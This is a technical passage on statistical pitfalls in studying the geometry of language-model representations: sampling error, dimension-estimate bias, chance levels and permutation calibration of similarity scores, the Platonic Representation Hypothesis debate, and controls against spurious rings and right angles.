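With 20 activations per value, the squared distance between the centroids is twice its true size. If the model did not distinguish the two values at all, their centroids would still be about 3.2 apart, the same as the true distance between the means in this example. Rare concept values can therefore look more distant than common ones just because they have fewer activations. One remedy is to split the data in half, compute d in each half, and take the dot product of the two results. The errors in the halves are independent, so the product equals the true squared distance, |δ|², on average.

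The last column concerns three equally spaced values, A, B and C, on a straight line. An error in the centroid of B moves the end of the step from A to B and the start of the step from B to C, changing the two steps in opposite directions. This lowers their dot product by tr Σ/n, and the straight line appears to zigzag. The check suggested in the previous section, whether steps between neighbouring values are parallel, therefore requires knowing how large an angle sampling error alone would produce. Using separate activations for the two steps helps, but with 20 activations per centroid the expected cosine is only 0.5.

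If the groups differ in size, the squared error is tr Σ/n_A + tr Σ/n_B, so the smaller group limits the accuracy. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when the concept examples are fixed, the variance of the difference in means falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples. But a large comparison group cannot make up for a small concept group. With 20 concept examples and 20,000 comparison examples, the cosine in our example rises only from 0.71 to 0.82.

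*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the error on real data. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. For each dataset, the study compared a vector computed from 500 matched pairs of activations with vectors computed from random subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, although it rose faster for some datasets than for others. The study suggests that about 150 pairs are usually enough.

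These cosines are slightly too high, because each subset is part of the set that produced the reference vector. Even if the pairs contained only noise, a subset of 150 would have a cosine of about √(150/500) = 0.55 with the reference. Correcting for the overlap lowers the cosine from 0.95 to about 0.93 for 150 pairs, and from 0.90 to about 0.87 for 100 pairs. This changes the conclusion little for these datasets, but 150 pairs may be too few for a concept with a weaker signal.

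A researcher can check a new dataset by splitting it into random halves and measuring the cosine c between the directions estimated from each half. The cosine between the full-sample direction and the true one is then about √(2c/(1 + c)). If c = 0.5, the full-sample direction has a cosine of about 0.82 with the true direction. This covers only the error from having few activations. If every prompt shares a template, the template affects both halves in the same way, so the check does not detect its effect.

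Matched pairs reduce the error without more text, because the error then depends on the scatter of the differences within pairs. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the day names within each web excerpt, the scatter around each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. The number of excerpts needed for a given error is proportional to the squared scatter, so a study that compares days within the same excerpts needs about an eighth as many for the same error in the plane of the ring.

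The number of concept values also limits the measured dimension. K centroids span at most K − 1 dimensions, or six for the days of the week, and sampling error tends to spread them across all of these dimensions. Seven true means on a perfect ring have a participation ratio (the soft count of directions introduced earlier) of 2. If each centroid's squared error equals the ring's squared radius, the measured value will be about 3.8. With pure noise, it will be close to 6. A high dimension for a handful of centroids may therefore result only from having too few prompts for each.

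### Dimensions

The bias goes the other way for a cloud of single activations. The participation ratio γ is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If D directions have equal variance and the others have none, γ = D. Adding a direction with very little variance hardly changes γ, but it raises the rank by one, because the rank counts every direction with any variance.

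Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the usual estimate is too low when the sample is small. For P inputs,

1/γ_naive ≈ 1/γ + 1/P.

If the true value is 100, the estimate is about 33 with 50 inputs, 83 with 500 and 98 with 5,000. The full formula has another term, 1/Q, which matters in brain research because researchers record only Q of a much larger number of neurons. Language models don't have this sampling error because researchers can read every coordinate of an activation.

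The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves. For mean-centered activations, the denominator of γ is the average squared dot product over all P² pairs, including each activation paired with itself. Suppose every activation has length 1. The numerator is then 1, and pairs of different inputs have an average squared dot product of 1/γ. Each self-pair gives 1, and self-pairs make up 1/P of all pairs, so they add about 1/P to the denominator.

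The bias is larger if some activations are much longer than others. Chun and colleagues account for this by replacing 1/P with 1/(Pψ), where ψ is the square of the activations' mean squared length, divided by the mean fourth power of their lengths. ψ equals 1 when all the lengths are the same. If ψ is 0.5, an estimate from 500 inputs falls from 83 to 71. This is another reason to leave out the unusually long activations at the start of a sequence.

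Their correction averages only over combinations of different inputs, which gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator. Dividing one by the other brings back a small bias, which is usually negligible by comparison. Subtracting the mean introduces products of up to four inputs, so the method needs at least four. The corrected estimate also varies somewhat more from one sample to the next. In simulated data with a true value of 50, it stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

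Chun and colleagues then tested the correction on a Llama 3 base model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. They used 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Korean and Kazakh, and took the activation at the last token of each sentence. They drew random subsets 50 times and averaged the participation ratio over the languages. In the last layer, the naive estimate depended strongly on the number of sentences, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. Almost all of the improvement came from correcting for repeated inputs. Correcting for repeated coordinates made little difference, as expected when all of them are available.

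They also compared layers using a tenth of the sentences, or about 48 per language. The naive estimates were much too low but still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The formula explains why the estimates preserved this pattern but understated the differences between layers. With 48 inputs, true values of 20 and 100 would come out as about 14 and 32, so a fivefold difference shrinks to just over twofold. If the sample sizes are equal and the lengths are similarly even, naive estimates can therefore show which of two layers has more dimensions, but not by how much.

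The true dimension of these activations is unknown, so the test can show that the corrected estimate is stable but not that it is right. The correction also assumes that the inputs are a random sample from a larger population. If a claim concerns only a complete grid of questions, such as the 144 month questions of Engels and colleagues, that grid is the whole population and no correction is needed. But for a claim about calendar questions in general, no formula can account for the variation that other templates would add.

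Chun and colleagues also apply the correction within small neighbourhoods to estimate intrinsic dimension, as an alternative to estimators based on neighbour distances, such as TwoNN. In noisy simulated data, their estimate came close to the true local dimension as the neighbourhoods shrank, while TwoNN's was far too high. The noise correction in that test needs two noisy recordings of each input, but a language model normally gives the same activation both times.

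### Similarity scores and their chance levels

Researchers also ask whether two models, or two layers of one model, arrange the same inputs in the same way. The coordinates of the two representations have no common meaning and may differ in number, so a similarity score has to compare relations between inputs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. For each model, one subtracts the mean activation and makes a table of the dot products between every two inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treating each as one long vector. If the rows of X and Y are the centred activations of the n inputs in the two models,

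CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It does not change if one rotates a cloud or rescales it evenly, but it does change if one stretches the cloud in one direction.

Mutual nearest neighbours compares which inputs are close together in two models, but not how far apart those inputs are. For each input, it finds the k nearest neighbours in each model and computes the fraction that appear in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

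Neither score is zero for unrelated models, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. If two models' arrangements of n inputs are unrelated, the second model's k nearest neighbours of an input are a random choice from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of the first model's k neighbours therefore has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them, which is the chance level for the mutual nearest neighbour score. This level does not depend on the width of the model (the number of coordinates in an activation). It is just under 0.01 with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, and one third with k = 2 and seven weekday centroids.

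For CKA, self-pairs cause trouble again. The diagonal of each table holds the squared lengths of the activations. These are positive in both tables, so the tables resemble each other even when the models are unrelated. Averaged over every possible way of matching up the inputs, CKA is exactly

√(γ_X γ_Y) / (n − 1),

where γ_X and γ_Y are the uncorrected participation ratios. If both models spread their variance evenly over d coordinates, this is about d/(n + d), which grows in proportion to d/n while d is small compared with n. For 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 inputs it is 0.80.

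Real activations are less evenly spread across dimensions, so their chance level of CKA is lower. If both models have a true participation ratio of 100, the chance level is about 0.09 for 1,024 inputs but 0.42 for 140, the size of the weekday prompt set. A CKA of 0.5 between two models on those 140 prompts would therefore be very weak evidence that their representations are similar.

The inflation also occurs when the models share some structure. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, even if the true similarity is low. In the evenly spread example, a true CKA of 0.25 would be measured as about 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for unrelated models.

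An unbiased version of CKA leaves out the self-pairs by removing the diagonals of the tables, and it also adjusts for the mean. Representational similarity analysis, an older method from neuroscience, leaves them out by correlating the distances between different inputs. Its chance level stayed near zero at every width Gröger and colleagues tried.

Searching over layers inflates any of these scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. If the scores of unrelated layers vary with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum over M pairs exceeds their mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M). For independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of 144 (two models with 12 layers each) is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 (two with 32 layers each) is about 3.2. Neighbouring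 layers are similar, so the real increase is smaller, but it still favours deeper models. Larger models are usually deeper and wider, so the biases from depth and width can look like a trend towards greater similarity.

### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and layer search together by measuring what chance produces in the same analysis:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, T.
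2. Shuffle which input in one model goes with which input in the other. Use the same shuffle for all the layers of the second model, so that its layers keep their relation to one another.
3. Recompute every layer pair and take the maximum again. Repeat this with at least 200 shuffles.
4. Put T and the shuffled maxima in order and take the 95th percentile as the threshold, τ.
5. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

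With a threshold of 0.20, an observed maximum of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125, and a perfect score stays at 1. In the earlier example, a true CKA of 0.25 was measured as 0.85, and a threshold of 0.80 corrects it to 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because the maximum still grows with the number of pairs. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled maxima that reach T, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. With 500 shuffles, it cannot fall below about 0.002.

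Comparing a similarity score with scores from shuffled inputs assumes that any matching of the inputs would be equally likely if the models had nothing in common. Groups of related inputs break this assumption, so Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that keep the groups intact. For example, in a curated set of 140 prompts that puts seven days into 20 templates, shuffling all the prompts freely shows only whether the two models share any structure, which could come from the templates. Shuffling the days separately within each template shows whether both models respond to the day. Testing whether they arrange the days in the same way requires reassigning the seven day names consistently across all the templates, which keeps each day's cluster together and changes only which day it stands for. There are 5,040 such assignments, few enough to try them all.

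### The dispute over what different models share

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They based it partly on similarity scores that rose with the capability of the language model. If they are right, we should be able to learn something about a concept's geometry in other models by studying it in one.

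Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with calibration, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the captions to 12 language models and the images to 17 vision models, then compared all 204 pairs of models. The ratio of width to sample size ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each measure, they correlated the highest score over all layers with the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
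|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | Dot products without self-pairs | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | Which inputs are nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | Which inputs are fairly near | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

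The models do still share some global structure, since all 204 pairs also scored significantly above chance on the global measures. Calibration weakened the increase in global similarity with capability, but for linear CKA a correlation of 0.45 remained. The global trend may not have been strong even before calibration. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues themselves reported only a "very weak trend" for CKA. That is compatible with a correlation of 0.86, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not by how much.

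Gröger and colleagues also found that the agreement on neighbours does not extend to exact distances. They used a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs that are very close together, and at the narrowest setting they found no significant similarity for most pairs. However, the raw scores at that setting were already near 1, because each input counts as similar to almost nothing but itself, so the test may have had little power to detect agreement.

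In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either property could explain the difference in results. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network linking all the inputs. A tree on n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that both models' trees share.

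They then made versions of both measures that take distance into account. After dividing each model's distances by their 90th percentile, they gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t),

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models. A smaller t demands closer agreement. They used the same 1,024 captioned images, the same number of model pairs and the same calibration, with 500 shuffles.

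Without distances, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both measures. Both scores generally rose with model size, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. Requiring the distances to agree lowered both scores by similar amounts. The table gives the average calibrated score as a share of the score without distances.

| t | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Nearest neighbours (local) | Spanning tree (global) |
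|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Part of this fall comes from the measure itself, since a smaller t reduces the weight of every imperfect match. You et al. therefore also tested whether the scores still rose with model size, using rank correlations, which do not change if all the scores shrink by the same factor. For language models, the average correlation within a family was 0.91 for neighbours and 0.77 for trees without distances, but these fell to 0.29 and 0.13 at t = 0.0001. For vision models, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.36 for neighbours and from 0.89 to −0.17 for trees. At this strictest setting, 89.7% of pairs were still significant for neighbours but only 40.2% for trees, so scale does make some difference. The researchers found a similar pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

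There is therefore fairly good evidence that models agree less on distances than on which inputs are linked, but it is less clear that the agreement is global. You and colleagues acknowledge that the individual links in a spanning tree need not be long. The tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these account for at least half of its links. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the overlap between the trees on these model pairs mostly repeats the overlap between nearest neighbours. The other links also agree more often than chance would predict, which suggests that models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but it has not been established whether larger models share more of it.

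*From Plato to Aristotle* also challenges the calibration of Gröger and colleagues. The chance level of CKA rises with the effective dimension of the activations, as in the formula above. When the inputs are shuffled, the maximum score across layers therefore tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that score highest when the inputs are correctly matched. The threshold can then be too strict for some models, and this alone could remove a trend. Unbiased CKA already corrects for self-pairs, and its correlation with capability was still 0.65 before calibration, which is consistent with the objection. It would be fairer to choose the layers on one set of inputs and calculate the calibrated score on another.

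Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the sample size. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the sample, which still covers fairly broad categories. Among a million, they are the closest 0.001%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the collection in this way and found a weaker relationship between neighbour agreement and language performance. Two models may therefore both place pictures of birds near each other but differ in which birds they place closest together.

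## Ruling out angles and shapes that appear without concept structure

Angles and shapes have chance levels, just as similarity scores do. A right angle between two concept directions, a triangle of centroids or an arc in a plot can come from the number of dimensions, how a researcher estimated the directions, or simple facts about which words occur together.

### Right angles in thousands of dimensions

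Suppose a and b are random unit vectors in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Their cosine is the sum of the d products a_i b_i. Each product averages zero, because a_i is positive as often as it is negative. Both a_i² and b_i² average 1/d, so each product has variance 1/d². The products are uncorrelated, so their sum has variance d × 1/d² = 1/d.

A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, this is 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within one degree of 90. Even among 1,000 random directions, which form 499,500 pairs, the largest cosine is about 0.08. A cosine of 0.01 between the directions for politeness and past tense is thus what two arbitrary directions would give. A cosine of 0.2 would be much more surprising, because it is nearly 13 standard deviations from zero.

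Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which raises the size of cosine expected by chance. For random vectors drawn from a centred cloud with participation ratio γ, a typical cosine is about 1/√γ, or 0.1 if γ is 100. Measuring the baseline is safer than assuming 1/√d, for example by estimating directions for many unrelated concepts from the same number of activations.

### Right angles in a hierarchy of categories

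In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) made right angles part of a theory of categories. Their earlier work covered contrasts between pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen". A category such as "animal" has no natural opposite, so they looked for a vector that represents membership in the category.

Adding the animal vector to the model's final activation should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. At the last layer, adding a vector ℓ changes the log odds between two words by the dot product of ℓ with the difference between their output vectors. The animal vector must therefore have the same dot product with the output vectors for "dog" and "eagle". Park and colleagues show that, with a suitable origin, this dot product is some constant b for every animal word and zero for every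 other word, and they set the squared length of the animal vector to b. They prove that ℓ_animal is perpendicular to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal, so the vector for a subcategory is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular vector.

They also prove that k mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can set their probabilities freely. A simplex is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

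To test the theory, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each category contained all the words below it, so "dog" counted as both a mammal and an animal. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They also whitened the model's 2,048-dimensional output vectors. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method handles only single-token concepts, so it cannot test whether the model places "Babe Ruth" among baseball players.

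When Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, the projections of the held-out 30% were close to the predicted value, and those of random words were close to zero. After they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words' projections were also close to zero. This is good evidence that the output vectors carry information about most of these categories.

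The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was also close to zero, as predicted. Replacing the parent with a random category moved the cosine far from zero. This is mostly arithmetic, because subtracting an unrelated vector of equal length from the child gives a cosine of about −0.71. But the comparison shows that this right angle differs from the near-orthogonality of random vectors, because it requires the child and parent vectors to have a large positive dot product, equal to the parent's squared length.

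Overlapping word lists can make the difference between a child vector and its parent vector perpendicular to the parent, even when the words share no meaning. Suppose a parent has N words, a child has n of them, and all the word vectors are mutually perpendicular with squared length s. The parent's average vector then has squared length s/N. The dot product of the two averages is (1/nN) × ns, which is also s/N, so the difference between child and parent is exactly perpendicular to the parent. This holds for any subset of any list of such words. Park and colleagues found that the right angle remained after shuffling.

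They therefore estimated parent and child from separate random draws of 70% of their words. If the word vectors are perpendicular, the expected cosine for a parent with N words and a child with n is then −0.3/√(N/n − 0.4), or −0.24 when the child has half the parent's words. The cosine was roughly −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but near zero for the real ones, so overlapping word lists alone cannot explain the result.

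Part of the result is still close to automatic. If the subcategories together make up the parent, the parent's average is the weighted average of theirs. The child-minus-parent differences, weighted the same way, then sum to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. Park and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis instead of plain averages, so this applies only approximately, but the small variation among the individual cosines is still stronger evidence than their average of about zero. The right angles also depend on the whitening, since the cosines were not close to zero with centring alone.

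Park and colleagues also report an intervention in which they added the plant-to-animal direction. This raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed those of reptile words against mammal words by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs. In any context, these changes follow directly from dot products between the direction and the output vectors, so they describe the same geometry again and are not independent evidence about the model's behaviour.

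### The same patterns in meaningless groups

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies Park and colleagues' code to cases where the theory should fail. The critics made five nonsense categories of roughly 100 words each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories formed simplices and showed the same right angles as the animal categories. The animal categories also showed this geometry in a random, untrained output matrix. The critics expected words for joy to have negative values on the sadness axis, since the two are opposites, but the words were centred near zero.

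Critics trace the right angles to whitening and high dimension. If the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening can make all the output vectors exactly perpendicular, and the theorem then holds for any invented hierarchy. Gemma-2B has about 125 tokens per dimension, so its output vectors cannot all be exactly perpendicular, but the critics argue that most will still be nearly perpendicular.

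Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and five random centroids in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a four-dimensional simplex. The shape alone therefore gives no information about the categories. A better test is whether held-out words fall near the correct corner.

The objection to right angles is strong against the plots but weaker against the tests with separate samples. A reader of the criticism pointed out that the plots use the same words to define the axes and to plot the points, so any group of words will land where the theory predicts. The reader also noted that the original code seems to make the second axis perpendicular to the first before plotting. Shuffling the output vectors makes every category meaningless, and in that condition the right angles disappeared once Park and colleagues drew separate samples.

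The emotion words are harder to interpret. Texts about joy have much in common with texts about sadness, so a shared emotional component could cancel the contrast between them and leave a cosine near zero. Whatever the reason, a right angle between two concepts does not show that they are unrelated.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept the hierarchical pattern as real and explain it through word co-occurrence. Words that are close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. "Tree", for example, co-occurs more with "plant" than with "organism". Nava and Wyart assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance in the hierarchy, and built word vectors from that formula alone. The child-minus-parent vectors were again nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors, and shuffling the parents moved the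 cosines well away from zero.

Nava and Wyart's theory also predicts the principal components. In a symmetrical tree, swapping two sibling branches leaves every similarity unchanged, so the main components contrast siblings. Broad splits, such as plants against animals, come before finer ones, such as birds against fish. To test this, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each starting word and measured how much the top k predicted components overlapped with the observed ones. Random directions would overlap by k/15 on average. For both simple word vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors, the overlap was much higher than with shuffled labels, with and without whitening.

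A hierarchy in the output vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Gemma may still have learned its hierarchy from more than pairwise co-occurrence, since a model with a richer understanding of animals would also give related words similar vectors.

### Why a cycle of similarities produces a ring

Suppose the similarity between any two values of a concept depends only on how far apart they are around a cycle. For the four seasons, let the dot product be 1 between a season and itself, 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between opposites. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the similarity matrix is

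| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the previous row moved one place to the right. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Its eigenvectors, the patterns that the matrix only rescales, are always sines and cosines. To see why, let c_j be the similarity at a distance of j steps around a cycle of n values, and multiply the matrix by the wave cos(2πmi/n), where i is the position and m is the number of waves per cycle. The result at position i is

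Σ_j c_j cos(2πm(i + j)/n) = [Σ_j c_j cos(2πmj/n)] cos(2πmi/n).

The sine terms cancel because the similarity is the same j steps forward and j steps back. This leaves the original wave multiplied by the number in brackets, which is its eigenvalue. The same argument works for the sine wave.

In the example, the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 2.2, and subtracting the mean removes it. The cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) and the sine (0, 1, 0, −1) both have eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 2(0.5) + 0.2 = 0.2.

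Principal component analysis scales each pattern to length 1 and multiplies it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first two coordinates of the seasons are then (0.63, 0), (0, 0.63), (−0.63, 0) and (0, −0.63), which lie on a circle in calendar order. The third coordinate alternates between 0.22 and −0.22, so the ring bends like a saddle. The first two coordinates account for 1.6 of the total variance of 1.8, or 89%.

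A ring appears in the top two components only if the wave with one cycle has the largest eigenvalue, which generally means that neighbours are more similar than distant values. If all seven days were equally similar to each other, their six eigenvalues would be equal and PCA would choose an arbitrary plane. The ring therefore shows little more than that similarity falls with distance around the week. This also explains the overlap problem in Wurgaft and colleagues' month prompts, where the number of starting months that two answers share depends only on how far apart the answers are. Averaging by answer then creates a circulant matrix even if the model stores the months in no order.

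### Predicting the ring from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced such similarities to ordinary text. In 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, they measured how often each pair of words occurs within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. They converted the counts to

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

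where P_ij is the probability of the pair and P_i the frequency of word i. M_ij is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts. Word2vec, an older method of the same kind as GloVe, approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of this matrix.

For pairs of months, M_ij depends mainly on the interval between them and falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The matrix for the months is therefore nearly circulant, and the word vectors should form a ring. For many evenly spaced values, the amplitude of the wave with n cycles per year should be

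a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The wave with n = 1 gives the ring, and the others add ripples of decreasing size. For years of history, which do not repeat, the theory predicts an open curve whose waves have non-integer frequencies.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word vectors from Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is May". The plots show the predicted rings, open curves and ripples. The theory appears to get the frequencies and relative amplitudes right, but usually not the absolute scale, because its simple version ignores the real matrix's negative eigenvalues. The evidence is mainly visual, which is weaker than a numerical score on held-out data. Karkada and colleagues also left "May" out when computing the principal components of the word vectors, because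 its use as a verb moves its vector away from those of the other months.

If co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance around the year, then under the theory the ring can account for at most about 63% of the variance among the twelve months, however slow the decay. A much larger share would require another explanation.

The ring appears even without direct co-occurrence between months. Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month entry of the matrix to zero, and word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle. The information came from other seasonal words, such as "ski", which occurs more with "December" than with "August". Vectors built from only the months and ten seasonal words also recovered the circle, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

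This helps explain why GPT-2 has rings for days and months but cannot do calendar arithmetic. A model can form such a ring by learning which words occur together, even if it never uses the ring to calculate.

### Arcs and waves from ordered data

Ordered values that do not form a cycle often produce an arch or horseshoe in the first two principal components. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured the distance between two members by how often the two disagreed, then compressed the long distances. Multidimensional scaling, which turns distances into a map, produced two horseshoes, one for each party. They showed that a single left-to-right ordering is enough to produce a horseshoe when only the short distances are reliable.

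PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture, and a small example shows why. In the model, each bill divides the members at one point on the left-right line. Four members voting on three bills might have the records (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Each step along the line changes the vote on a different bill, so the steps are at right angles even though the members differ only in their position on the line. The first two principal components place the members in an arch, at (−0.85, −0.35), (−0.35, 0.35), (0.35, 0.35) and (0.85, −0.35).

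The first component gives the order of the members and accounts for 68% of the variance. The second separates the ends from the middle and accounts for 20%, and the third, a zigzag, accounts for the remaining 12%. With many members, these shares approach 61%, 15% and 7%. Someone who saw only the plot might call the second component "extremism", although the model of voting contains no such variable. The vote records do follow a bent path, so PCA did not create the bend, but it would be a mistake to treat each component as a separate concept.

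Language models could produce the same pattern when representing years if each decade gains some associations and loses others. Smooth responses can also produce it. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) found that signals that vary smoothly or have small shifts in time give components that look like oscillations. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that very different datasets can have similar components, which makes it hard to infer a cause from a component's shape.

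*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the effect of small shifts. Suppose many neurons respond with the same bump z(t), but each with its own small delay or advance τ. For small shifts,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ z′(t).

One component then follows the bump and the next follows its slope z′(t), which is positive on one side and negative on the other. This looks like a wave, although nothing oscillates. The coordinates of an activation could behave the same way if each responds to a slightly different stretch of a timeline.

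Changing the range of values helps show whether a bend means anything. Karkada and colleagues found that the curve for historical years has much the same shape whichever first and last years they choose. Its middle is near 1860 for the years 1700 to 2020 but near 1960 for 1900 to 2020, so the middle does not mark a historical turning point. They also found small kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss those years. A feature tied to particular events should stay at the same dates when the range changes.

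A horseshoe whose ends curl inwards can also resemble a ring. The distance between the first and last values in the full activation space can distinguish the two. In a cycle such as the months, December should be about as far from January as January is from February. On an open curve, where similarity falls steadily as values get further apart in the sequence, the two ends are the most distant pair.

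### Controls to run

Four controls cover most of these explanations, and each leaves others open.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Effects of dimension, group size and the fitting method | Any real difference between the groups, including word frequency |
| Random word groups matched for frequency | Effects of frequency and of grouping words at all | Topic and co-occurrence |
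| Untrained model | Effects of the architecture, the tokenizer and shared wording in the prompts | Anything learned in training, however simple |
| Raw token embeddings | The claim that the layers had to compute the structure from context | How the embeddings acquired it, and whether later layers use it |

As with similarity scores, the whole analysis should be repeated for each shuffle of the labels, including any choice of layer. The score also has to depend on the labels. Shuffling the names of seven centroids doesn't move the points, so a measure of roundness would stay the same. A count of how many calendar neighbours are also neighbours on the ring would change. If some categories contain others, the shuffle should keep the nesting, and parent and child should be estimated from separate samples, as Park and colleagues did.

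Each group of unrelated words should match the concept words in part of speech, frequency and token count, and a few hundred such groups give a baseline. For an ordered concept, testing another ordered list also helps. Karkada and colleagues found that number words, which are ordered but not tied to seasons, did not restore the ring of months, which shows that seasonal associations matter.

An untrained model has the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights, and should receive the same prompts. Its activations will still have some structure, because prompts that share words tend to have similar activations. For example, the ring caused by overlapping starting months would probably still appear. Several random initializations are better than one, since a single network may produce an unusual pattern by chance.

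Raw token embeddings, the model's stored vectors for its tokens, show whether a shape exists before the first layer. Changes between the embeddings and later layers can be more informative. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the month names alone, "May" stayed out of place on the ring of months throughout the layers. When the names followed "The month of the year is", "May" moved towards its proper place across the layers, so the model was using context in that case. Comparison with word vectors trained only on co-occurrence also shows how much of a shape a very simple model of text would learn.

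These controls separate two criticisms of a pattern. The first is that it isn't evidence about a concept, because the same analysis also produces it from data that do not contain the concept. This applies to the simplices of nonsense words and the right angles from overlapping lists. The second is that the pattern is real but expected, because it follows from something simple that the model learned. This applies to the ring of months. The activations do have that arrangement, and a later layer could read the month from it, but the ring alone is weak evidence for a dedicated calendar mechanism. Departures from the predicted shape, such as the kinks at the world wars, may be more informative about what the model has learned.

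## Testing a measured geometry by changing the model's activations

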